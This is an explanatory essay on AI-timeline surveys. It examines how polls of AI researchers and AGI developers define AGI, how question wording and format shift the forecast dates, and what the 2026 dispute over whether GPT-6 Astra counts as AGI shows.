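# Can polls of AGI developers tell us when AGI will arrive, how large it will be and how it will work?

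## What would a poll about AGI be estimating, and who answers it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether such a system exists and what would show that one does. They have polled one another about AGI since the 1970s, mostly to find out when it will arrive.

A poll about AGI can ask for more than a date. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the answers of 21 people who filled in a questionnaire in March 2009 at AGI-09, a Washington conference for people who work on AGI. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology firms, two did research at large corporations, one ran part of a nonprofit and one was a software patent attorney. They estimated when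 a machine would pass a Turing test (hold a conversation well enough to pass for a human), match a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science and surpass people altogether. They also gave their views on what kind of software the machine would run on, whether it would have a body and whether it would need a quantum computer. Most of them favoured a design that combines several approaches.

### Date, design and size

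The 2009 questions concern the date of AGI and its design. Its size is a third target. A poll can be informative about one of these and nearly worthless about another, so they need separate treatment.

A single year is an incomplete answer to the question of when AGI will arrive, because "2040" might mean even odds by 2040 or near certainty. The 2009 team therefore asked each person for the years by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of arriving, along with a best guess. Some answers were still unclear. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley that collects and runs such polls, found one participant who apparently didn't use "best guess" to mean even odds (the individual answers are in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*).

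Design covers any feature of the system that people could check once it existed, apart from its date and its size. It includes the system's architecture, meaning its components, how they connect and how the system learns. It also includes embodiment, for which the 2009 options were a physical body, a virtual one or next to none. Another design question is whether AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) allowed for that in its poll of 2012–13, where the list of promising research approaches included methods "currently completely unknown". Design also includes behavioural traits that people can observe without knowing how the system works inside, such as whether it explains its own decisions truthfully.

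Answers about AGI's design depend more on the pollster than answers about its date do, because the pollster has to write the list of designs and respondents mostly pick from it, while years are a scale that everyone shares. Müller and Bostrom call their list "an eclectic mix" and attach little significance to the particular options. They included the question partly to get respondents thinking about what AGI would involve before they named a year, so the answers are a weak basis for forecasting AGI's architecture.

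Size causes the most trouble, because people use the word for at least four quantities:

- the length of the source code, in lines or bytes;
- the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a trained model that learning sets;
- training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes;
- the computing power that the finished system needs to run, in operations per second.

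A system's parameter count, training compute, running compute and source code don't always grow together. For the neural networks behind most current language models, engineers use the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes in training. Running the model takes about 2 × N operations per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and about 2 × 10¹² operations per second to produce ten tokens a second. Doubling the text would double the training compute, but the parameter count and the compute needed to run the model would not change, and the source code could stay the same. A forecast that AGI will be "ten times larger" than an existing system can't be checked unless the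 forecaster says which measure of size they mean.

Which quantity matters also depends on the expected design. In 2009, someone who expected AGI to be a large hand-coded knowledge base, one of the options at AGI-09, would have measured its size by the amount of code and the number of entries, and might have had no use for a parameter count. Someone who expected an emulation of the human brain would have cared about the power needed to run it. So people who are wrong about the design will probably also be wrong about the size, or will have estimated a quantity that turns out not to matter.

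### Polls, elicitations and tournaments

People call all of these exercises polls, but they borrow from methods with different aims.

An opinion poll measures what a population thinks. In August 2024, Pew Research Center polled 5,410 American adults from a randomly selected panel about AI. It surveyed AI experts separately. A poll of the public like Pew's succeeds if its sample resembles the population, even if the population is wrong about AI.

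Expert elicitation estimates a quantity in the world for which data are lacking by having a small number of specialists state probabilities under a structured procedure. The 2009 study comes from this tradition. Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* traces the study's questions to several earlier elicitations, particularly one by Morgan, Adams and Keith on aerosol forcing, the effect of airborne particles on the Earth's heat balance. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), accordingly calls the study an assessment of expert opinion. Aerosol forcing has a value today that better measurement can narrow down, but no measurement can narrow down the year in which AGI arrives.

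The biggest surveys in the field are hybrids. AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016, and for the 2023 round Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, recruited 2,778 people, as a pollster would, and then questioned them more as an elicitor would. For each milestone a respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents see fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and fill in the years; the other half see fixed years and fill in the probabilities. The team then fits a gamma distribution, a curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points and averages the curves:

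F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

Fᵢ(t) is the probability respondent i gives that the milestone will have happened by year t, and F(t) is the average of these probabilities across respondents. The headline "50% year" is the year when F reaches one half. Müller and Bostrom instead report the median of the respondents' individual answers, so two polls with identical answers could report different years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, groups surveys and elicitation under one heading. That is fair to current practice, but it can obscure the difference between measuring a group's opinions and getting accurate forecasts from it. A large, representative sample ensures only the first.

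Unlike both of those methods, a scored forecasting tournament checks answers against events. The organisers set the resolution criteria (the conditions under which an answer will count as right) in advance, then score everyone once the outcome is known. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% probability scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not.

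The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly, includes questions that can be checked this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes one from the April and May 2026 round, which asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success at the end of that year. The task's length is measured in hours of human expert effort, on a benchmark kept by the research organisation METR. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* checks an earlier forecast, of the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 model passed the forecasters' median estimate a year early.

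### Reliability, validity and calibration

Three standards apply to the answers, and an answer can meet one of them while failing the others.

A poll is reliable if the same question gets the same answer when asked again. In 2019, researchers resurveyed some participants in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the year by which this group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076. Some respondents may have had good reasons to change their minds in those three years, so the shift may not be pure noise. But a new sample in 2019 gave 2060, close to the 2058 from the full 2016 survey, although the definition differed slightly. A stable average across samples is therefore weak evidence that individual researchers have stable views.

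A poll answer is valid if it measures what it is said to measure. One LEAP result clearly failed this test because of how it was reported, not because of the question. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and their average was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this forecast of opinion as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity even if the two numbers happen to be close. It corrected the wording after a critique, according to the comments under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

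A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about seven in ten of the events they call 70% likely occur. AGI will arrive at most once, so its date can never show whether anyone is calibrated. Narrower milestones can help. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 of them, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, but each respondent saw only four. The combined answers will eventually be enough to test the group's average, but four per person are far too few to tell a well-calibrated researcher from a lucky one.

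### Who has answered

Müller and Bostrom describe most of the early polls, and AI Impacts keeps a list that runs into the 2020s. The numbers of respondents in the four AI Impacts rounds come from its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Year | Group | Number | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | British and American computer scientists in or near machine intelligence | 67 | Date; industrial spin-off; links with brain studies; risk of takeover |
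| 2006 | Participants in AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College | 123 on the main question | Date; when science will understand the brain well enough to simulate thought |
| 2007 | Respondents to an online survey | 888 | Date |
| 2009 | AGI-09 attendees | 21 | Date; design; effect of funding; risk of harm |
| 2011 | Winter Intelligence Conference attendees | 35 | Date, among others |
| 2012–13 | Attendees of AGI and philosophy-of-AI conferences, Greek AI researchers, most-cited AI authors | 170 | Date; design; step to superintelligence; consequences |
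| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences | 352 | Date; dates for single tasks and occupations; consequences |
| 2018 | Attendees of ICML, IJCAI and HLAI | 164 | Date |
| 2019 | Researchers at NeurIPS and ICML | 296 | Date; dates for narrower capabilities |
| 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | Much as in 2016 |
| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | Much as in 2016, plus the nature of future systems |
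| 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | 1,580 | Date; pace of progress; consequences |

Nothing in the right-hand column is a size in any of the four senses. The closest items concern what drives progress. Müller and Bostrom listed faster hardware and large datasets among the approaches that might contribute to it, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have advanced if the cost of computing had fallen half as much. Neither question yields an estimate of how large AGI will be.

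The groups polled also changed. Early pollsters went to conferences where people cared about the question. Since 2016 the typical respondent has been someone who published a paper at a large AI conference, whatever its subject. LEAP polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with an accurate record on earlier forecasting questions. None of the polls in the table set out to survey AI company staff, though many of these staff will have answered as conference authors.

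How many of all these people were trying to build AGI? A count from 2020 gives a rough idea. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched publications, websites, company databases and code repositories for every active project with that aim. They found 72, a number they regard as a lower bound. Most were tiny. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some of those were one person's hobby. Another 23 had roughly five to fifteen people, 13 had fifteen to thirty, and two had thirty to fifty. Only four were larger: DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Even at the top of each range, the 68 smaller projects come to just under a thousand people. (The size classes also reflect funding and publications, so this is a loose figure.)

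The 2023 survey drew on a far larger pool: its 2,778 replies, at a response rate of 15%, imply about 18,500 invitations. If all of that thousand had published at the six venues, they would have received about one invitation in twenty, though the hobbyists are unlikely to have published there. DeepMind and OpenAI would add to the share, and the strict group has surely grown since 2020, but most of the pool worked on something else. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out deep-learning projects unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because deep learning would otherwise have dominated the count. By that rule Google Brain, one of the best-known machine-learning groups at the time, did not qualify, and a search of Amazon, Apple and Alibaba found no AGI projects. An author from any of these companies could take part in the AI Impacts survey without being an AGI developer.

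Polls of AGI developers in the strict sense are therefore few and old. The AGI-09 poll has 21 respondents, the 2011 conference poll has 35, and the AGI group within Müller and Bostrom's sample has 72. Together they provide at most 128 questionnaires, all from 2009 to 2012 or shortly after, and some people filled in more than one. An unknown number of the 164 questionnaires from 2018 may also count. AGI developers are also the respondents with the most invested in the answer, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that people who choose to work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it early.

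## Do respondents mean the same thing by AGI?

Researchers who give different dates for AGI sometimes mean different things by it. Müller and Bostrom avoided the term in their 2012–13 questionnaire so that respondents wouldn't associate the questionnaire with a particular camp, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead. The AI Impacts surveys use the same name for a much harder target. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures it with a test score.

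| Definition | What the system must do | Compared with | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2012–13 poll | Most human professions, at least as well | A typical human | None |
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | Every task, better | Human workers | Works unaided and costs less |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work, better | Humans | Highly autonomous |
| AGI, 2025 test score | Ten areas of cognition, at least as well | A well-educated adult | None |

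The AI Impacts definition is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, because a machine that does every task better than human workers can also do most professions as well as a typical person. A consistent respondent will therefore never give the AI Impacts target an earlier date than Müller and Bostrom's.

The shared name has already caused a mix-up. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the research organisation RAND reports that AI authors surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI even odds by 2047. The summary correctly describes the target as outperforming people at every task. A later chapter attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording, most professions at a typical human's level, to the same survey. Müller and Bostrom's own respondents had a median of 2040, so a reader who trusted that chapter would conclude that researchers had pushed AGI back seven years during a decade of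 fast progress. In fact the 2023 respondents were dating a harder machine. (RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the review, and that its researchers had to correct conflated concepts along the way.)

Even with the right wording attached, respondents have to interpret it. Müller and Bostrom wrote afterwards that they should perhaps have said whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people have. A machine that could drive, serve in shops and clean might do the jobs of a large share of workers but cover very few professions. One expert objected that they couldn't say what a "typical human" was. A typical human can't perform surgery, so the phrase has to mean a typical surgeon to set any standard for that task. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, makes a similar point about hiring and describes how Google DeepMind's researchers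 deal with the problem. They compare AI with skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and call a system "competent AGI" if it beats the 50th percentile of those people and "expert AGI" if it beats the 90th.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This definition has the same problem with "most", and it also doesn't specify whose prices determine the value.

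Hendrycks and colleagues measure AGI using ten components of cognition, each weighted at 10%. The components come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to organise human mental abilities. On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage a particular weakness. Because the weights are equal, a system with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory would score 90%, although an employee who retained nothing from one day to the next would be unfit for most jobs. The scale also covers only cognition, so a system that couldn't lay bricks could score 100% but wouldn't count as HLMI as AI Impacts defines it.

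People also disagree about whether a system has to be in use to count as AGI. RAND's review distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### What mixed definitions do to a median

Suppose a pollster asks ten people when AGI will arrive and leaves the term undefined. Six have an easy definition in mind and four a hard one:

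- easy: 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2034, 2036;
- hard: 2060, 2070, 2080, 2090.

The median of ten answers is the midpoint between the fifth and the sixth. Here those are 2034 and 2036, so the pollster reports 2035.

Now suppose that the people who answered 2031 and 2034 switch to the hard definition. They had always expected the harder machine in 2065 and 2075 respectively, so they now give those dates. The ten answers become 2030, 2032, 2033, 2036, 2060, 2065, 2070, 2075, 2080 and 2090. The median is now 2062.5, more than 27 years later, although nobody has changed their mind about the technology. If only the second person had switched, the median would have been 2048, which falls in a gap between 2036 and 2060 when none of the ten expects anything to happen. The mean moves less, from 2049.6 to 2057.1 when both switch, but both values fall in the same gap.

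Averaging probability curves, as the AI Impacts team does, has the same weakness. Let w be the share of respondents with the easy definition, and let E(t) and H(t) be the average probabilities that the two groups give for arrival by year t. The pooled curve is

F(t) = w × E(t) + (1 − w) × H(t)

With w = 0.6, F reaches one half once E reaches about 0.83, even if H is still zero. With w = 0.4, the easy group contributes at most 0.4, even once it is certain. The remaining 0.1 has to come from the hard group, so F reaches one half only once H reaches about 0.17. As w falls below one half, the headline year jumps later if the two curves lie far apart and moves later gradually if they overlap.

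The dates for two definitions can realistically differ by several decades. In the 2023 survey, the dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, were 69 years apart. Meanings also change between polls. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call superintelligence. A shift towards that meaning would make later polls give later dates. If companies persuade people that existing products are AGI, later polls will give earlier dates.

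### Writing the test in advance

One remedy is to say exactly what will count as AGI. Metaculus, a website that scores users' forecasts, attaches resolution criteria to each question so that everyone is forecasting the same event.

Setting explicit criteria for AGI narrows the target. According to RAND's review, the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that set a lower bar than many definitions do. RAND argues that narrow targets are easier to hit, so forecasts of them will probably give earlier dates than answers to broad survey questions. That is plausible where the criteria amount to a few tests, because a developer can build a system that passes those tests and can't do much else. It isn't true of all criteria, since some on Metaculus include robotics, which the ten-part cognitive score leaves out.

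Even a forecasting question that names a test and a score can be ambiguous. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra through two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% on one that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. If a forecasting question had asked whether any AI would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, the answer would have depended on which harness counted, and the question's writer could easily have left that out.

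ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. So a test result can resolve a forecasting question without establishing whether AGI has arrived.

### Letting a panel decide

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel, LEAP, when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The institute can score the answers by polling the panel again, without having to write a test that captures everything people mean by AGI. But respondents are forecasting the panel's opinion, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks the panel will take five years to agree that it exists should answer 2040.

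The LEAP question behind the misreported 23% shows how easily people lose sight of the difference. It gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to compare. In 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the institute's report had run together three quantities:

- the probability that progress will be rapid;
- the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer;
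- the share of the panel that will answer "rapid".

The institute had asked for the share. A footnote described this figure as the probability of the panel's choice, but the main text described it as the probability of rapid progress.

These quantities come apart even for a perfect reasoner. In titotal's example, a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She is 90% sure that the panel will recognise it if it happens, and gives a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid" when progress has been slower. Her probability that the panel says "rapid" is

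0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

That is 13 points above her probability of rapid progress. If she thought the panel had a 10% chance of error in either case, the figure would be 28%.

The best estimate of the share of panellists who will say "rapid" also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose she expects 90% of them to say "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Under squared error, which LEAP uses, she should give the average of the two figures weighted by their probabilities, about 36%. Under absolute error she should give the median, 20%. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long questionnaire, and the scenario question alone ran to three and a half pages. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, said afterwards that he had misread it. Nobody can now tell how many of the answers behind the 23% were estimates of a share and how many were probabilities of rapid progress.

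According to titotal, the institute corrected the wording in three places but defended the design. It argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so it could never score a plain question about progress. Ezra Karger of the institute said that a stubborn panellist who will answer "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully forecast what the other panellists will say. He also said that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that one question out of 18 didn't undermine the rest.

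Karger's defence is a good reason to ask about the panel, but it doesn't justify leaving out the plain question. titotal proposed asking both, which would lengthen the survey slightly and show how far each person's view of AI differs from their view of the panel. Asking both wouldn't address a separate complaint from Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error. Even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by the end of 2030, so panellists who expected less had no scenario to choose.

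### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Most polls assume that AGI doesn't exist yet. Since OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, people in the industry have disputed even that.

At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of this exchange at length and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Brockman also said he believed that Astra met the bar for AGI. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI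 "a very poorly defined term". Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. He gave no definition either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that such announcements confuse the debate and that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports. Marcus and Miles Brundage once listed ten very different tasks and proposed that completing eight of them would be strong evidence of an AI's generality. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with that list and many older proposals, and observes that researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

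Other people are sure whether AGI has arrived, and each answer follows from a definition. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI. They treat generality as separate from skill, so they count an early chatbot as general even though it was clumsy, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at a narrow task. The consultancy Forrester concluded in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra met the definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. On the other side, Musser quotes Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, who helped run the 2009 poll. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and computing power. Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. An economist might count doing the same work faster as most of what AGI requires.

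The same test results can also support opposite verdicts. At its highest effort setting, with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, so it was at least as good as a typical human on these games. But the AI Impacts definition also requires the machine to be cheaper. ARC Prize puts the cost of that configuration at $17,332 on its semi-private set of games, and it paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted. The same money would have bought about 1,350 human attempts, far more than one per game in the set.

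Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, still places AGI in the future. His latest estimate is 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, which adds that he admits to using urgent language partly to make governments and the public pay attention. In *AI #197*, thezvi calls OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

Müller and Bostrom's form let respondents choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". On a similar form today, someone who agreed with Agüera y Arcas that AGI already exists would have no truthful answer. If pollsters dropped such people, the remaining respondents would tend to use more demanding definitions, and the median forecast would be later.

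### Disagreement under a fixed definition

Researchers disagree about the technology as well as the definition of AGI. According to RAND's review, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when the definition is fixed.

Müller and Bostrom's results lend this some support. All their respondents read the same definition of HLMI. The median year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 2040, but the mean was 2081, the standard deviation was 153 years, and seven people answered "never". The scale ran to the year 5000, so a few extremely late answers can inflate both the mean and the standard deviation. The vague word "most" in the definition may also account for some of the spread.

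A question from LEAP leaves less room for interpretation. The institute asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. According to RAND's review, a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. There is little room to disagree about what the problems are, although people can disagree about how much human help is allowed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced a proposed proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Independent mathematicians had yet to check it when AGI Society published its assessment. If the proof holds and the question resolves as a success for AI, an answer of 30% will have a squared error of 0.49 and an answer of 81% about 0.04.

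## How far does the wording of a question change the answer?

Two people who read the same definition of AGI and hold the same views about the technology can still give dates decades apart if a pollster asks them the question differently. AI Impacts has measured this effect since 2016 by randomly assigning survey respondents to different versions of a question. The groups should hold much the same views on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

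### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, 1,714 people answered AI Impacts' question about HLMI, which covers every task, and 774 others answered its question about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Grace and colleagues report a pooled forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the pooled forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

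These dates are in the wrong order, because full automation should come no later than HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation. If anything, full automation should come a little sooner, since the occupation question only requires that someone could build the machines. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so none contradicted themselves, but the two pooled forecasts can't both be right.

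The same thing has happened in all four rounds. The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years | Wait for full automation ÷ wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
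| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the two dates has narrowed since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. The ratio of the longer wait to the shorter one has grown in every round. Published figures for the same round can differ by a few years because, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, turning the answers into a curve takes several judgement calls.

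The unpooled answers from 2016 are even further apart. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent to the direct question gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years, a thousand times the 0.01% that the median respondent to the occupation question gave full automation in the same period.

### Why the two answers differ

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list some differences between the questions that might matter. The published numbers allow a rough test of several explanations.

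Respondents may simply read the questions differently. A nurse's job might seem to include being trusted and being legally responsible, which a list of nursing tasks would leave out. AI Impacts tried to prevent this. Both versions told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". But in the occupation version that instruction belongs to the definition of a single automatable occupation. In the questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) used, the later definition of full automation doesn't repeat it. Some readers do miss it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which is what the instruction rules out. (Since language models drafted most of that review, the slip is only weak evidence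 of how researchers read the question.)

Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so someone who expects a war or a collapse might give a later date for full automation. But this can't explain much of the gap. The HLMI forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives 30% by 2037. The forecast for full automation was only 10% by then. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have had to believe there was about a two-in-three chance that a disruption would stop AI within 14 years.

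The most likely cause of the difference is the list of questions that came first. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents did the same for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that would happen. In 2016 the median answer was 100 years for this late occupation and 90 years for all occupations. Respondents had more or less answered the general question before they reached it. The HLMI group didn't have to think of a hard case.

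It's less clear whether the list distorts the answer or improves it. Respondents may have put each harder job some way after the last one to look consistent, which would make 2116 an artefact. Or the list may have reminded them of jobs they'd otherwise have overlooked, and 2047 is the less considered answer. The 2016 medians don't fit pure spacing very well. If the form listed the jobs in the order in which AI Impacts reports them, respondents put retail salespeople earlier than surgeons, although they had just dated surgeons. The answers also already conflict before the end of the list, because the median for the job of AI researcher alone was 50 years, ten years later than for machines that do every task, which would include AI research. Respondents know that job first-hand and can easily think of parts that look hard to automate. In 2023, when they named an occupation that would be among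 the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, which covers their own work.

AI Impacts could settle how much the list matters by asking some people about all occupations without the list, and others about every task after giving dates for a list of hard tasks. So far it has always changed the noun and the lead-up together, so the 69-year gap reflects the combined effect of both. Critics sometimes miss this. For example, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) attributes the gap "essentially" to swapping the word "tasks" for "occupations".

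A third estimate comes from asking people about past progress. AI Impacts asked how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need 15 more at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This supports the earlier date only mildly because, as Grace and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before AI as a whole does.

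All of these explanations are more plausible if people answer quickly. Grace and colleagues estimate that the median respondent spent 16 minutes on the whole 2023 survey, for a $50 reward. Only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Of the 2,752 people who answered questions about milestones, 206 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because an event can't become less likely to have happened by a later date. Many respondents were probably forming their views as they filled in the survey, since a list of jobs wouldn't shift a settled view about AGI by 69 years.

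### Asking for a year or for a probability

The other large experiment keeps the description of the machine the same and varies how respondents give their forecasts. Half fill in years for fixed probabilities, and half fill in probabilities for fixed years (for HLMI, 10, 20 and 40 years ahead). Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve, F(t), a person's probability that HLMI exists within t years. The first half solve equations such as F(t) = 0.5 for t, and the second half report F(10), F(20) and F(40). Someone who says "even odds in 40 years" should therefore also say "50%" when asked about 40 years.

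Respondents give later forecasts when asked for a probability by a given date than when asked how many years it will take to reach a given probability. In 2016, the median respondent asked for years put even odds 40 years away, but the median respondent asked for the probability at 40 years gave 30%. In 2023, the pooled forecast reached 50% after 17 years among the 875 people who gave years, and after 34 years among the 837 who gave probabilities. The format alone moved the date from 2040 to 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from averaging the two groups together.

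People asked for the probability of an event by a given year have made later forecasts than people asked for the year by which it reaches a given probability, in every round for which Grace and colleagues report the comparison. Before polling researchers, AI Impacts had found the same among members of the public recruited online. The size of the effect is less certain. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) compared individual forecasts for HLMI, adjusting for region, gender, seniority and citations. Its estimate implies that asking for years shortened the wait by about 29%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 49%. In the much larger 2023 sample, asking for years halved the pooled wait.

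The 2016 medians suggest that the effect depends on how far away the event seems.

| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 13.5 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon's job | 30 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
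| All occupations | 90 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 1% | 10% | 30% within 40 years |

The HLMI question stopped at 40 years because of a typing error in 2016, which AI Impacts has kept so that later rounds stay comparable. For the job of truck driver, both halves put even odds at ten years. For surgeon, one half put even odds at 30 years and the other at 50. For the job of AI researcher, one half put even odds at 50 years, while the other gave only a 10% chance by then. People seem to have a fairly firm idea of what might happen in ten years, but a much looser one for 50 years.

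The two formats may bias answers in opposite directions. Asking for the year of a 90% chance assumes that such a year exists, and a respondent who doubts it has to write "never" in a box meant for a number. Asking for the chance within ten years invites a small number from anyone who thinks AGI is far off. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

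The choice of format affects comparisons with older polls, which asked respondents to name a year. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040, while the 2023 poll's median of 2047 combines answers from two formats. The half of the 2023 sample that answered in the old format also gave 2040, but for a machine that is harder to build than the one Müller and Bostrom asked about.

### Percentages or odds

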